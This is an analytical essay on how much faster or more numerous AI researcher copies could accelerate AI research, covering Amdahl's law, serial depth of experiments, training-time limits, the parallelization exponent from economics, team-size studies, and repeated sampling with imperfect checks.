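One worker who thinks 30 times as fast as a person can finish sequential work sooner than a team of 30 who think at human pace. Given 30 separate bugs that each take a person an hour, the fast worker and the team both finish in an hour, though the fast worker fixes the first bug after two minutes and can use what it learned on the rest. With a proof of 30 hour-long steps, where each step needs the result of the last, the fast worker again takes an hour. The team may take 30 hours, because nobody can do step 20 before step 19. The other members can check finished steps or look for a shorter route, but neither is sure to save time.

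When total output is equal, one fast worker seems at least as good as many slow ones, and has no colleagues to brief. Hanson's emulated workers would have roughly this choice, since the cost of running one rises in proportion to its speed. Today's models offer a less even trade at the extremes. In Dean's example, running one copy at 30 times the speed means giving up 440 slower ones.

Whether that is worth it depends on the work. A problem that needs one unbroken chain of 10 million tokens would take two and a half days at 45 tokens a second and two hours at 1,350. But if a project needs a trillion tokens of separate small tasks, the slow arrangement finishes in 14 hours and the fast one takes more than eight days. The middle arrangement finishes the chain in about six hours and the small tasks in 14. On these assumptions, a moderate increase in speed barely reduces total output, so a company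 should probably make it before adding more slow copies. The fastest arrangement makes sense only for the few chains of work that hold up everything else.

A fast worker may still lack knowledge that a varied team has. A statistician who needs a chemist's judgement could study chemistry at 30 times normal speed and finish a three-year course in about five weeks, but asking a chemist takes minutes. This is a good reason to prefer a team of different people or different models to one fast worker, but a weaker reason to prefer 30 copies of one model, because they all start with the same expertise. The copies do have more working memory between them. Most leading models can hold about a million tokens at once, so 30 copies could keep 30 million tokens of papers and code in view, while a single fast copy would have to read the papers in batches and rely on its notes for the earlier ones.

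Waiting also takes away some of the advantage of thinking faster. If a task needs half an hour of thinking at human pace followed by a ten-minute test, an ordinary worker takes 40 minutes and one who thinks 30 times as fast takes 11, which is less than four times as fast. The fast worker can make up for this by starting other tasks while the test runs, and with ten other tasks available it would still do the work of 30 people. It cannot do this if all the other tasks depend on the test result, which is common in research that relies on experiments.

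Waiting for people would also slow down a fast copy. If a copy thinks at 30 times human speed, a human colleague who takes ten minutes to answer a question holds it up for the equivalent of five hours. This would probably happen often, since people at OpenAI stepped in during many of their agents' longer tasks.

Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting for the reply, and standard speed for long tasks that the model does alone. OpenAI, however, says that Ultrafast lets its researchers fit several rounds of experiments into a working day, whereas before they commonly launched a batch overnight and read the results in the morning. That gain depends on most of the night having gone to the model's own work rather than to running the experiments. Dean guessed that an AI company would value copies and speed about equally through 2027 and then shift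 slightly towards speed in 2028, as each additional copy added less.

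## Steps in AI research that faster thinking cannot shorten

Suppose a research question takes ten experiments that run for three days each, and nobody can design the next one before seeing the result of the last. The experiments take 30 days whether the laboratory employs one researcher or a thousand. Faster thinking would shorten only the time between experiments.

This project has a serial depth of ten experiments. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step must wait for the one before. A large project can have a very low serial depth. If the ten experiments tested unrelated ideas, a laboratory with enough chips could run them all at once and finish in three days.

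The unrelated experiments would also take 30 days if there were only enough chips to run one at a time, but more chips would shorten that. In practice, more chips often remove only part of the wait. A three-day experiment might take a day and a half on twice as many chips, but at least a few hours however many chips were available. The rest of the three days is due to a shortage of chips.

### Amdahl's law

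In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. The same reasoning applies to research. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and suppose that thinking becomes *s* times as fast. The thinking now takes *p/s* of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new gives

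*speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

If thinking takes 60% of a project's time and becomes 50 times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.012 = 0.412 of its original time, so it goes about 2.4 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

| Share of the project spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 50 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
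| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

The formula assumes that the researchers do the same experiments as before and don't think about the project while the experiments run. It also covers only one project, so it leaves out any other work a fast researcher does while waiting.

### From an idea to a trained model

The durations in this example are invented, but the stages are typical of a project to improve how a company trains its models.

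| Stage | Days at human speed | Days with thinking 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and choosing an idea | 10 | 0.2 |
| Writing and checking code | 30 | 0.6 |
| Running small experiments | 8 | 8 |
| Interpreting results and changing the design | 20 | 0.4 |
| Running larger trials | 22 | 22 |
| Evaluating the resulting model | 5 | 5 |
| Getting approval to use the idea | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 41.2 |

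Thinking falls from 60% of the project's time to 3%, so speeding it up further would hardly help. Shortening the larger trials by a quarter would save more time than eliminating the remaining thinking.

If the idea can be confirmed only in the company's next full training run, and that run takes 90 days, faster thinking shortens the project from 190 days to 131, making it only 1.4 times as fast.

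### How short a training run could be

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the weights so that the model predicts that text better, and make the adjustment. The next step starts from the adjusted weights. Within a step, the text must pass through the model's layers in order, and the chips then work back through the layers to calculate the adjustments.

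Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out how long this would take with unlimited chips:

*minimum time = (training tokens ÷ tokens per batch) × 4 × layers × delay per operation*

In one simplified estimate of training time, each layer of a model needs four large multiplications per training step, two on the way forward and two on the way back. Each multiplication is assumed to add a delay of nine millionths of a second, which covers starting the calculation on a chip and sending the result to other chips. For a model with a trillion weights and 100 layers, these delays add up to 3.6 thousandths of a second per step. Training it on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million would take five million steps, so the delays would total five hours.

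Training a large model actually takes weeks or months on a cluster of over 10,000 chips, according to *MCCL* (2026). Most of that time is due to a shortage of chips. Finishing the trillion-weight run in five hours would require more than 15 million H100s at typical efficiency, roughly ten times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The delays alone would make a run last three months only at around 2 × 10³¹ operations, more than 600,000 times Davidson's figure for GPT-4.

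Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. The chips use each batch to estimate which way to adjust the weights, and once the estimate is accurate, more text barely improves it. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes an equation from 2018 for the trade-off:

*(steps ÷ minimum steps − 1) × (tokens ÷ minimum tokens − 1) = 1*

By this equation, training a model to a given quality in 10% more than the minimum number of steps takes 11 times the minimum number of tokens. The equation also implies that the smallest possible batch makes the best use of data, which conflicts with experience. Schaipp therefore fitted a different formula, in which the best batch size grows as roughly the 0.57 power of the training data. With ten times the data, the best batch is 3.7 times as large and the run takes 2.7 times as many sequential steps. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete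 Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also found a minimum number of training steps, in models that repeatedly refine a whole passage instead of writing it token by token.

The limit on batch size changes during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it in two open models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The limit was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. They then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch size twice during the run, and got a slightly better result with 43% fewer steps. If batches of 17 million tokens also worked for the trillion-weight model, its minimum training time would fall from five hours to just over one.

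Adding chips brings smaller gains well before a training run reaches its minimum time, because the chips have to exchange results at every step. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reports training a 671-billion-weight model to a benchmark's target quality in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times the chips made the run 2.7 times as fast. The benchmark covers only a small part of a full training run, so these times don't show how long a company needs to train a model.

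Companies also choose how long to train. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and it estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If these together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the amount of effective training from a run of length *T* that must finish on a given date is proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the best length is 8.6 months. If AI workers made algorithms improve at ten times that rate, it would be about a month. Faster research would make long runs less attractive, but it wouldn't make any particular run finish sooner.

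### Failures, tests and approvals

In ordinary large-scale training, one broken chip can stop all the others. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a cluster of that size at Meta had a failure every 18 minutes and took up to ten minutes to restart, so only 44% of its time went to training. They divided the cluster into groups that each hold the whole model, so that a failure takes one group offline while the others keep training. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. A run that needs 40 days of training time would take 50 days instead of 91.

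Smaller clusters lose much less time to interruptions. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days but spent over 90% of its time training. ByteDance spent 97% of the time training over three months on 9,600 chips.

Faster thinking would help with failures that are hard to diagnose. When chips at Meta silently produced wrong numbers, engineers took several hours to several days to find the cause. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a fault that took 11 days to diagnose but wasted only 0.4 days of training. The cause was badly chosen training settings. AI workers could probably have diagnosed it much faster, but they could not have shortened any time spent rerunning the training to test an explanation.

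A company can give a model thousands of test tasks at once, so an evaluation takes about as long as its slowest task. At 62 tokens a second, a task that needs a million tokens takes four and a half hours. Running the model faster shortens this, but a test of whether an agent can manage a week-long experiment still takes at least a week, because the experiment has to run.

Faster AI thinking does not speed up human approval. If a reviewer needs two days to approve each of ten successive experiments, the 30-day chain becomes 50 days. The reviewer could approve a range of experiments in advance, which would remove most of the delay, but some would then be approved before the reviewer had seen the results that led to them. The company could also let an AI approve the experiments, but it would lose the human check.

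### Forethought's interviews

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have extra compute to run the copies. The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and then how long several years of ordinary AI progress would take.

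| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 60 years' in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' in about 4 months, 10 in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 |

Forethought summarized the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times, although the first researcher's three-year estimate is 1.5 times. All the estimates are far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour. Most of the researchers said the main obstacle was the time and compute that experiments take.

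Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how differently the researchers saw their work. If thinking becomes 30 times as fast and nothing else changes, a project that goes 1.5 times as fast must have spent about two thirds of its time on things other than thinking, compared with only about 7% for one that goes ten times as fast. The researchers' projects may have differed that much, but those who gave high estimates probably also expected the copies to do different and better experiments.

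Five people are too few to establish a typical figure, and none of them had worked with 30 fast copies of themselves. Forethought found them through its own contacts and thought their views best represented those of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

### The argument over *AI 2027*

Dean's compute estimates supplement the *AI 2027* forecast, which predicts much larger gains. AI research would go 5 times as fast once an AI could do all the coding that a company's best engineer does, and 25 times as fast once it could do the whole job of the best human researcher. An AI vastly better than any researcher would make research 250 times as fast, and a general superintelligence would make it 2,000 times as fast.

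Steve Newman, a software engineer, argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that large speedups in AI research are possible only if AI accelerates almost every part of the work. That work includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some of these will be harder to automate than others. By Amdahl's law, research can't go 2,000 times as fast if even one hour in a 2,000-hour working year stays as slow as before.

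The forecast had already answered a simpler version of this objection. Suppose that running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, but the AI is superb at choosing experiments. According to the forecast, progress could still more than double. This is correct, because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of experimental work, and better choices reduce the number of experiments needed for the same progress. Newman replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but that choosing experiments well can't make up for delays in every other activity.

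One AI 2027 author replied that the forecast's estimates already allowed for bottlenecks. Ryan Greenblatt, who is not an author, explained that part of Newman's objection didn't apply because the forecast defines each stage by the AI's weakest relevant skill. An AI therefore doesn't count as a superhuman researcher while a task that only people can do still holds up the work. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman accepted this and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each stage. He concluded instead that the stages might take longer to reach.

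That settles the point about tasks that AI can't do, but a superhuman researcher still has to wait for experiments. Greenblatt thought Newman should have concentrated on this delay. Pure mathematics, by contrast, needs no experiments, so Greenblatt would expect a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, running at 1,000 times human speed, to make progress more than 1,000 times as fast.

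The hypothetical 100-day project has 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting. Thinking at 50 times human speed would cut the 60 days to 1.2. To finish the project five times faster, in 20 days, researchers would also have to cut the waiting to about 19 days, which seems achievable. To finish it 25 times faster, in 4 days, they would have to cut the waiting to 2.8 days, a fourteenth of the original. Greenblatt thinks gains of this size are possible if experiments are chosen and run much better. Newman still found the largest multipliers hard to believe, though he acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong.

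Under Amdahl's law, slowing down researchers' thinking can delay a project far more than speeding it up can shorten the project. If thinking takes 60% of a project, slowing it 100-fold makes the project take about 60 times as long, while speeding it up 100-fold makes the project only about 2.5 times as fast. One commenter asked Newman to imagine a company of 300 mediocre researchers who think 100 times as slowly as normal, and suggested that if it would make far slower progress with the same compute, much faster and better researchers should make far quicker progress. Greenblatt and Lifland's SlowCorp comparison appeals to a similar intuition. The comparison is convincing only if fast researchers would also find ways to wait less.

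Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the forecast, argued more modestly in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that even with fixed compute, giving the same researchers higher serial speed must help somewhat, and that many small gains would compound. But gains in thinking speed alone don't compound for long. If thinking takes 60% of the time at human speed, going from 50 to 2,500 times human thinking speed raises the overall speedup only from 2.4 to 2.5.

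### Ways round the limit

The most direct way to wait less is to run smaller experiments. If nine of the ten three-day experiments worked just as well at a size that takes three hours, and only the last needed full size, the chain would take about four days instead of 30. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if researchers used smaller experiments wherever they could. One said 5% and another said tenfold. One interviewee pointed out that some methods work only at large scale. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers improved GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2, so a small experiment could have led researchers to abandon a good idea.

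Running several possible next experiments at once saves time but uses more chips. Suppose a project needs ten three-day experiments in sequence, which would take 30 days. Each has two possible results, and the researchers know in advance which experiment would follow each result. They could run the first experiment together with both possible second ones, then do the same for each later pair. This would take 15 days and 15 experiments. Running all ten rounds at once would take three days but 1,023 experiments. AI workers could easily prepare that many designs, but nearly all the computation would be wasted, and an unexpected result would make the experiments prepared to follow it useless.

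Branching takes much less compute when the branches are short. To find the largest useful batch size, Merrill and colleagues continued training several copies of a partly trained model, each with a different batch size. Each copy ran for 2 billion tokens, out of a full training budget of 600 billion. The copies don't depend on each other, so with enough chips they can all run at once.

Stopping failed experiments early also shortens the chain. If six of the ten experiments were clearly failing after one day, stopping them then would reduce the total from 30 days to 18. Copies that watch every experiment around the clock could do this well, but they might stop some experiments too soon. For example, Merrill and colleagues expected a model's errors to jump whenever they changed the batch size and then to recover, so anyone who judged a larger batch by its first few steps might wrongly reject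 it.

Researchers can sometimes predict a result instead of running the experiment. Schaipp's formula gave almost the same rule for the best batch size when fitted to 68 training runs as when fitted to 246. The usual method failed with 68 runs, and the formula also failed with 34. Needing fewer runs saves a lot of compute, since the complete set behind the data took nearly a million chip-hours. But most of those runs could have been done at the same time, so the formula saves time only if the laboratory is short of chips or can skip a step that later steps must wait for. Even then, someone may have to check the prediction with a large run.

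Redesigning the work can remove waiting that looked unavoidable. In the MLCommons results, Hewlett Packard Enterprise cut a training benchmark from 475 minutes to 50 on the same rack of chips by shortening the warm-up phase and using smaller batches. Smaller batches usually require more steps, but a single rack has so few chips that reducing total computation mattered more than limiting the number of steps. A laboratory can also shift effort to research that involves less waiting. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested improving prompts and the software around a model, or making many specialized versions of it, because such work takes little compute.

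Shorter waits and faster thinking speed up a project much more together than separately. If these methods cut the 40 days of waiting in the 100-day project to ten, the project would take 70 days at human thinking speed, a speedup of 1.4. If thinking were also 50 times as fast, it would take about 11 days, a speedup of about nine.

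## What adding researchers has done for human science

A larger workforce can pursue more lines of research at once, even when it can't finish any one of them sooner. But some of the added researchers will duplicate others' work, so a thousand times as many researchers will probably not make progress a thousand times as fast. Human science gives some evidence of how much progress is lost this way, because the US research workforce grew more than 25-fold between 1948 and 2014.

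### The parallelization exponent

Economists usually describe the effect of extra researchers with a model from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models implied that growth would keep speeding up as research expanded, which had not happened. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write Jones's equation as

*growth rate of technology = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ*

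Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is the amount of research labour or spending, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The parallelization exponent, λ, measures how much adding researchers at a given moment increases the effective research effort. Doubling the researchers doubles the effective effort if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1.

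| λ | Effective effort with 2 times the workforce | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 178 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Duplication is one reason for λ to be below 1. A second team that designs the same algorithm as the first adds almost nothing, unlike a second factory, which doubles output by making the same goods.

Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas, and each researcher independently picks one at random. On average, 10 researchers test about 9.6 different ideas and 20 test 18, so doubling the workforce nearly doubles the number of ideas tested. With 100 researchers the field tests 63 ideas, and with 200 it tests 87, which is 37% more and corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. A thousand researchers test practically all the ideas, and another thousand add almost nothing. Real researchers avoid some of this duplication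 by reading each other's work, though they also tend to crowd into the most promising topics.

In this example λ falls as the workforce grows, whereas Jones's equation keeps it constant. With a constant λ above zero, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible, because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. He proposes that effective effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. If so, we can learn little from past growth in science about how many researchers a field could absorb.

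### Crowding and harder ideas

Extra researchers can also seem less productive because the easier discoveries have already been made, so even a researcher working alone would take longer to find the next one. Duplication is a separate problem. If ten people test the same idea at once, nine of them waste their time, however many good ideas remain.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research productivity (progress per researcher) had fallen sharply across industries, products and firms. In their best-known example, the computer industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density as it had in the early 1970s.

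The 18-fold increase doesn't show how much of the decline was due to crowding. If λ is 1, there was no crowding, and improvements had become 18 times as hard. If λ is 0.5, the extra researchers supplied only 4.2 times the effective effort, so improvements had become harder by the same factor. If λ is 0.25, improvements had become only about twice as hard.

The same ambiguity affects estimates for the whole economy. From 1948 to 2014, research input in the United States grew by 5.15% a year, and total factor productivity, the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41%. When both grow steadily, Jones's equation requires λ × 5.15 to equal β × 1.41, so any λ fits if β is 3.65 times as large. The next table shows what different values would mean if the workforce suddenly and permanently became a thousand times as large. It assumes that productivity was growing at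 its average rate before the change.

| λ | β that fits the same growth | Immediate speedup | Time for productivity to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 1,000 times | 12 weeks |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 178 times | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 32 times | 3 years |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 5.6 times | 12 years |

Bloom and colleagues' central estimate for the American economy, a β of about 3.1, assumes that λ is 1. Their data support the claim that progress per researcher has declined, but they can't show what would happen if a thousand times as many researchers started work tomorrow.

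### Why λ is hard to estimate

To separate λ from β, economists need periods when research labour and technology moved differently. If the workforce jumped one year while technology stayed about the same, the change in growth would reveal λ. But in the American data, the two rise together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues use the rule that a correlation of ρ multiplies the useful sample size by 1 − ρ², so 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations.

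Their best estimate of λ from these data was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Taken literally, 1.33 would mean that doubling the workforce more than doubled the effective effort, but the standard error is so large that λ could even be zero.

It is also unclear what to count as research. The American figure for researchers is spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of educated workers, so it counts spending on equipment as additional researchers. A λ estimated this way describes the expansion of entire research budgets, and may be too high for a laboratory that adds researchers without adding equipment.

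Erdil and colleagues estimated λ more precisely for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose contributors test proposed changes over many games. Using 255 measurements of the program's efficiency, they put λ at 0.392, with a standard error of 0.079. At that value, a thousandfold increase in input would give 15 times the effective effort. But they measured input by the number of tests run each day, so the estimate reflects the return to more experiments, not more programmers. Contributors may also run more tests when they have a promising idea, which would make testing look more effective than it is.

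The estimates for other kinds of software each used only one measurement of progress and relied heavily on prior assumptions. The 90% interval for computer vision ran from 0.29 to 6.0, so a thousand times as many researchers could be worth between 7 and a billion billion times the effort.

Reviews of published estimates generally give values below 1. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier results and found an average of about 0.2, which means that a thousandfold increase in researchers yields only four times the effort. It also found some evidence of publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour. The estimates listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.10 to 0.85, so the same increase would yield between 2 and 355 times the effort. Values between 0.2 and 0.8 all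 seem defensible for human research, but applying any of them to a sudden thousandfold increase is an extrapolation.

### Large and small teams

Researchers increasingly work in teams. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in the mid-1950s and 3.5 by 2000. Papers with several authors also receive more citations. In the 1990s, two-author papers received 1.74 times as many citations as single-author papers, or 13% fewer per author. Citation counts don't measure how much time each author spent, so they only roughly indicate what the second author added.

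Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, asked whether large and small teams produce different kinds of work. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, and published a later version of the study in *Nature* in 2019. Their measure of disruption was

*disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)*

*F* is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. A paper scores 1 if everyone who cites it cites none of its references, and −1 if everyone cites it together with its references. If *F* is 6, *B* is 2 and *R* is 12, the score is 0.2.

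Disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author and accounted for the papers' content. The pattern did not hold consistently in engineering and computing, where researchers often publish in conference proceedings that the database left out. This exception matters for AI research, which also relies heavily on conferences.

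Critics have since argued that the measure favours small teams. Large teams cite more references, and the longer a paper's reference list, the more likely someone who cites the paper will also cite something on the list. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) corrected for changes in citation habits and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations.

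Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the critics had counted only five years of citations, although work by small teams often takes longer to attract attention. Using the critics' statistical model, they too found an advantage for large teams after five years, but the advantage for small teams returned with ten years or more of citations. They got nearly the same results when they compared five and twenty years of citations for a single group of 676,831 papers from 2005.

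However, the length of the citation period does not settle the dispute. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from large teams' papers until their lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Large teams' papers then scored as more disruptive for every citation period from 2 to 30 years. They also devised a measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. By that measure, disruption rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

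The new measure was much better than the old one at distinguishing prize-winning papers from ordinary ones, but it may partly measure popularity. Suppose 100 other papers cite one of a paper's references, and none of them also cites the paper itself. The paper scores 0.09 against that reference if it has 10 citations and 0.91 if it has 1,000. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams both tend to have many citations.

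Whether to correct for long reference lists is also debatable. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains that long lists may be one way team size affects disruption. The correction removes a real effect if large teams cite more because they build more closely on earlier work, but it prevents a false one if they just have different citation habits. The small-team advantage now looks doubtful, but Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

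Neither side measures how much a researcher contributes. Even if a paper by ten people is a third more disruptive than a paper by one, the ten might have written several papers if they had worked separately. The dispute is therefore more useful for deciding how to group a million copies than for estimating what they would achieve.

### Large fields

Crowding can also affect a whole field, even if every team in it is small. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. They suggested that when too many papers appear at once, readers rely on work they already know, and new ideas compete so intensely that few gain wide attention.

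When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, while the share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to about 20%. Across all fields, the list of the 50 most-cited papers also became more stable. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next year's rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

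The proportion of highly disruptive papers, defined as the top 5% on the original index, fell as fields grew. Multiplying it by the number of papers gives the total:

| Papers a year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The first tenfold increase in papers gives about four times as many highly disruptive papers, and the second gives only 1.7 times as many. Over the whole range, this matches a λ of about 0.4. But the calculation counts papers instead of researchers and uses the disputed index, so I would not treat 0.4 as an estimate of λ.

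Large fields also tend to be older, and older fields may change less for reasons other than size. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans adjusted for differences between subjects and the passage of time. After these adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the correlation between successive rankings, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without them, the rise from 0.25 to 0.74 is almost 0.25 per tenfold increase. Field size still seems to matter, but much less than the unadjusted comparison suggests, and the study can't rule out other causes.

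### Brooks's law

In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks, who had managed a large operating-system project at IBM, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes up the time of the people who already understand the project. Suppose five newcomers each need four weeks to learn the work, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time during those weeks. Training them uses ten weeks of experienced labour. If the project has ten weeks left, the newcomers contribute 30 weeks of work after training, and the project gains 20. If it has only four weeks left, they contribute nothing and the project loses ten weeks of work.

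Larger teams also have more people to keep informed. In a group of *n* people, the number of possible pairs is

*n(n − 1) ÷ 2*

A team of five contains 10 pairs of people, a team of 50 contains 1,225, and a team of a million contains about 500 billion. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends 15 minutes of that talking to each colleague. A team of 40 then has 1,210 hours a week left for other work, and a team of 80 has 1,620. An 81st person adds no time for other work, because the extra conversations take 20 hours from that person and 20 hours from their colleagues. A team of 160 has only 40 hours left.

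Sensible organizations limit who has to talk to whom. If each person except the head reports to one manager, a million people need only 999,999 links. But information then has to pass through several people, and two teams in distant parts of the organization may not know they are working on the same problem.

### Which losses copying would remove

Copying should remove most of the work of training newcomers. If new copies start with an experienced copy's working memory, five of them could join the late software project without taking up anyone's time. Trammell expects such advantages to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together usefully.

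Copying also avoids hiring weaker candidates. Suppose a laboratory hires its best applicants first and then grows tenfold, and the later hires are on average 60% as productive as the original staff. The laboratory then has only 6.4 times as much labour. If its effective effort rises 3.2-fold, the apparent λ is 0.5, but after allowing for the weaker hires it is 0.62. Ten times as many copies of the original staff would then provide about 4.2 times the effort. Estimates of λ from human research may therefore be too low for AI copies.

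Other differences could make them too high. Human laboratories usually buy more equipment as they hire more people, whereas extra copies may have to share the same chips for experiments. Copies with identical weights may also choose the same ideas more often than people would. If all the researchers in the 100-idea example picked the same idea, the field would test only that idea, however many researchers it had.

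Copies of AI researchers can duplicate each other's discoveries. Checking a shared list before starting work would stop two copies from knowingly running the same experiment, but they may still describe one idea in different words, or find the same result by different routes before either has reported it.

Attention also remains limited, even though copies read much faster than people. A million copies each writing a 1,000-token report every day would produce a billion tokens a day. A copy with a million tokens of working memory could hold only a thousandth of that, so something would still have to decide which reports each copy reads.

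## Running more copies or letting fewer think longer

Duplicated work is sometimes useful. If a model rarely solves a problem, a laboratory can have a hundred copies try it separately, and only one has to succeed. The same compute could instead let one copy think a hundred times as long, or ten copies think ten times as long. A copy that thinks longer writes more reasoning, while a copy that thinks faster writes the same reasoning in less time.

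### Repeated sampling

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. The copies can all work at once, so with enough chips 300 attempts take little longer than one. But harder problems need many more attempts. Reaching a 50% chance of success takes 69 attempts at a 1% success rate and about 6,900 at 0.01%. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once a model has solved the easy problems, each additional one often takes exponentially more compute.

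Coverage is the share of problems on which at least one attempt is right. Putting a model's average success rate into the formula overestimates coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of a small Llama 3 model that solved 128 competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. The formula predicts 96% coverage with ten attempts, but the success rates on the individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. The formula also fails if the attempts aren't independent, for example when every copy starts from the same mistaken notes.

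An early study of repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), found that the share of problems the same model answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. But when a majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) chose one answer to each problem, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

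### Choosing among the answers

If only one of 100 answers is right and nobody can tell which, picking one at random succeeds 1% of the time, the same rate as a single attempt.

An imperfect check helps only up to a point. As *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explained, further attempts also produce more wrong answers that pass. Iyengar derives a formula for this. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is right and the check accepts it, and *s* the probability that the check accepts it whether right or wrong. If the laboratory submits one of the accepted answers at random, the probability that it is right is

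*(a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)*

The table applies this to a model with a 1% success rate and a check that accepts every right answer.

| Share of wrong answers that pass | Right answer after 100 attempts | After unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 44% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% | 17% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

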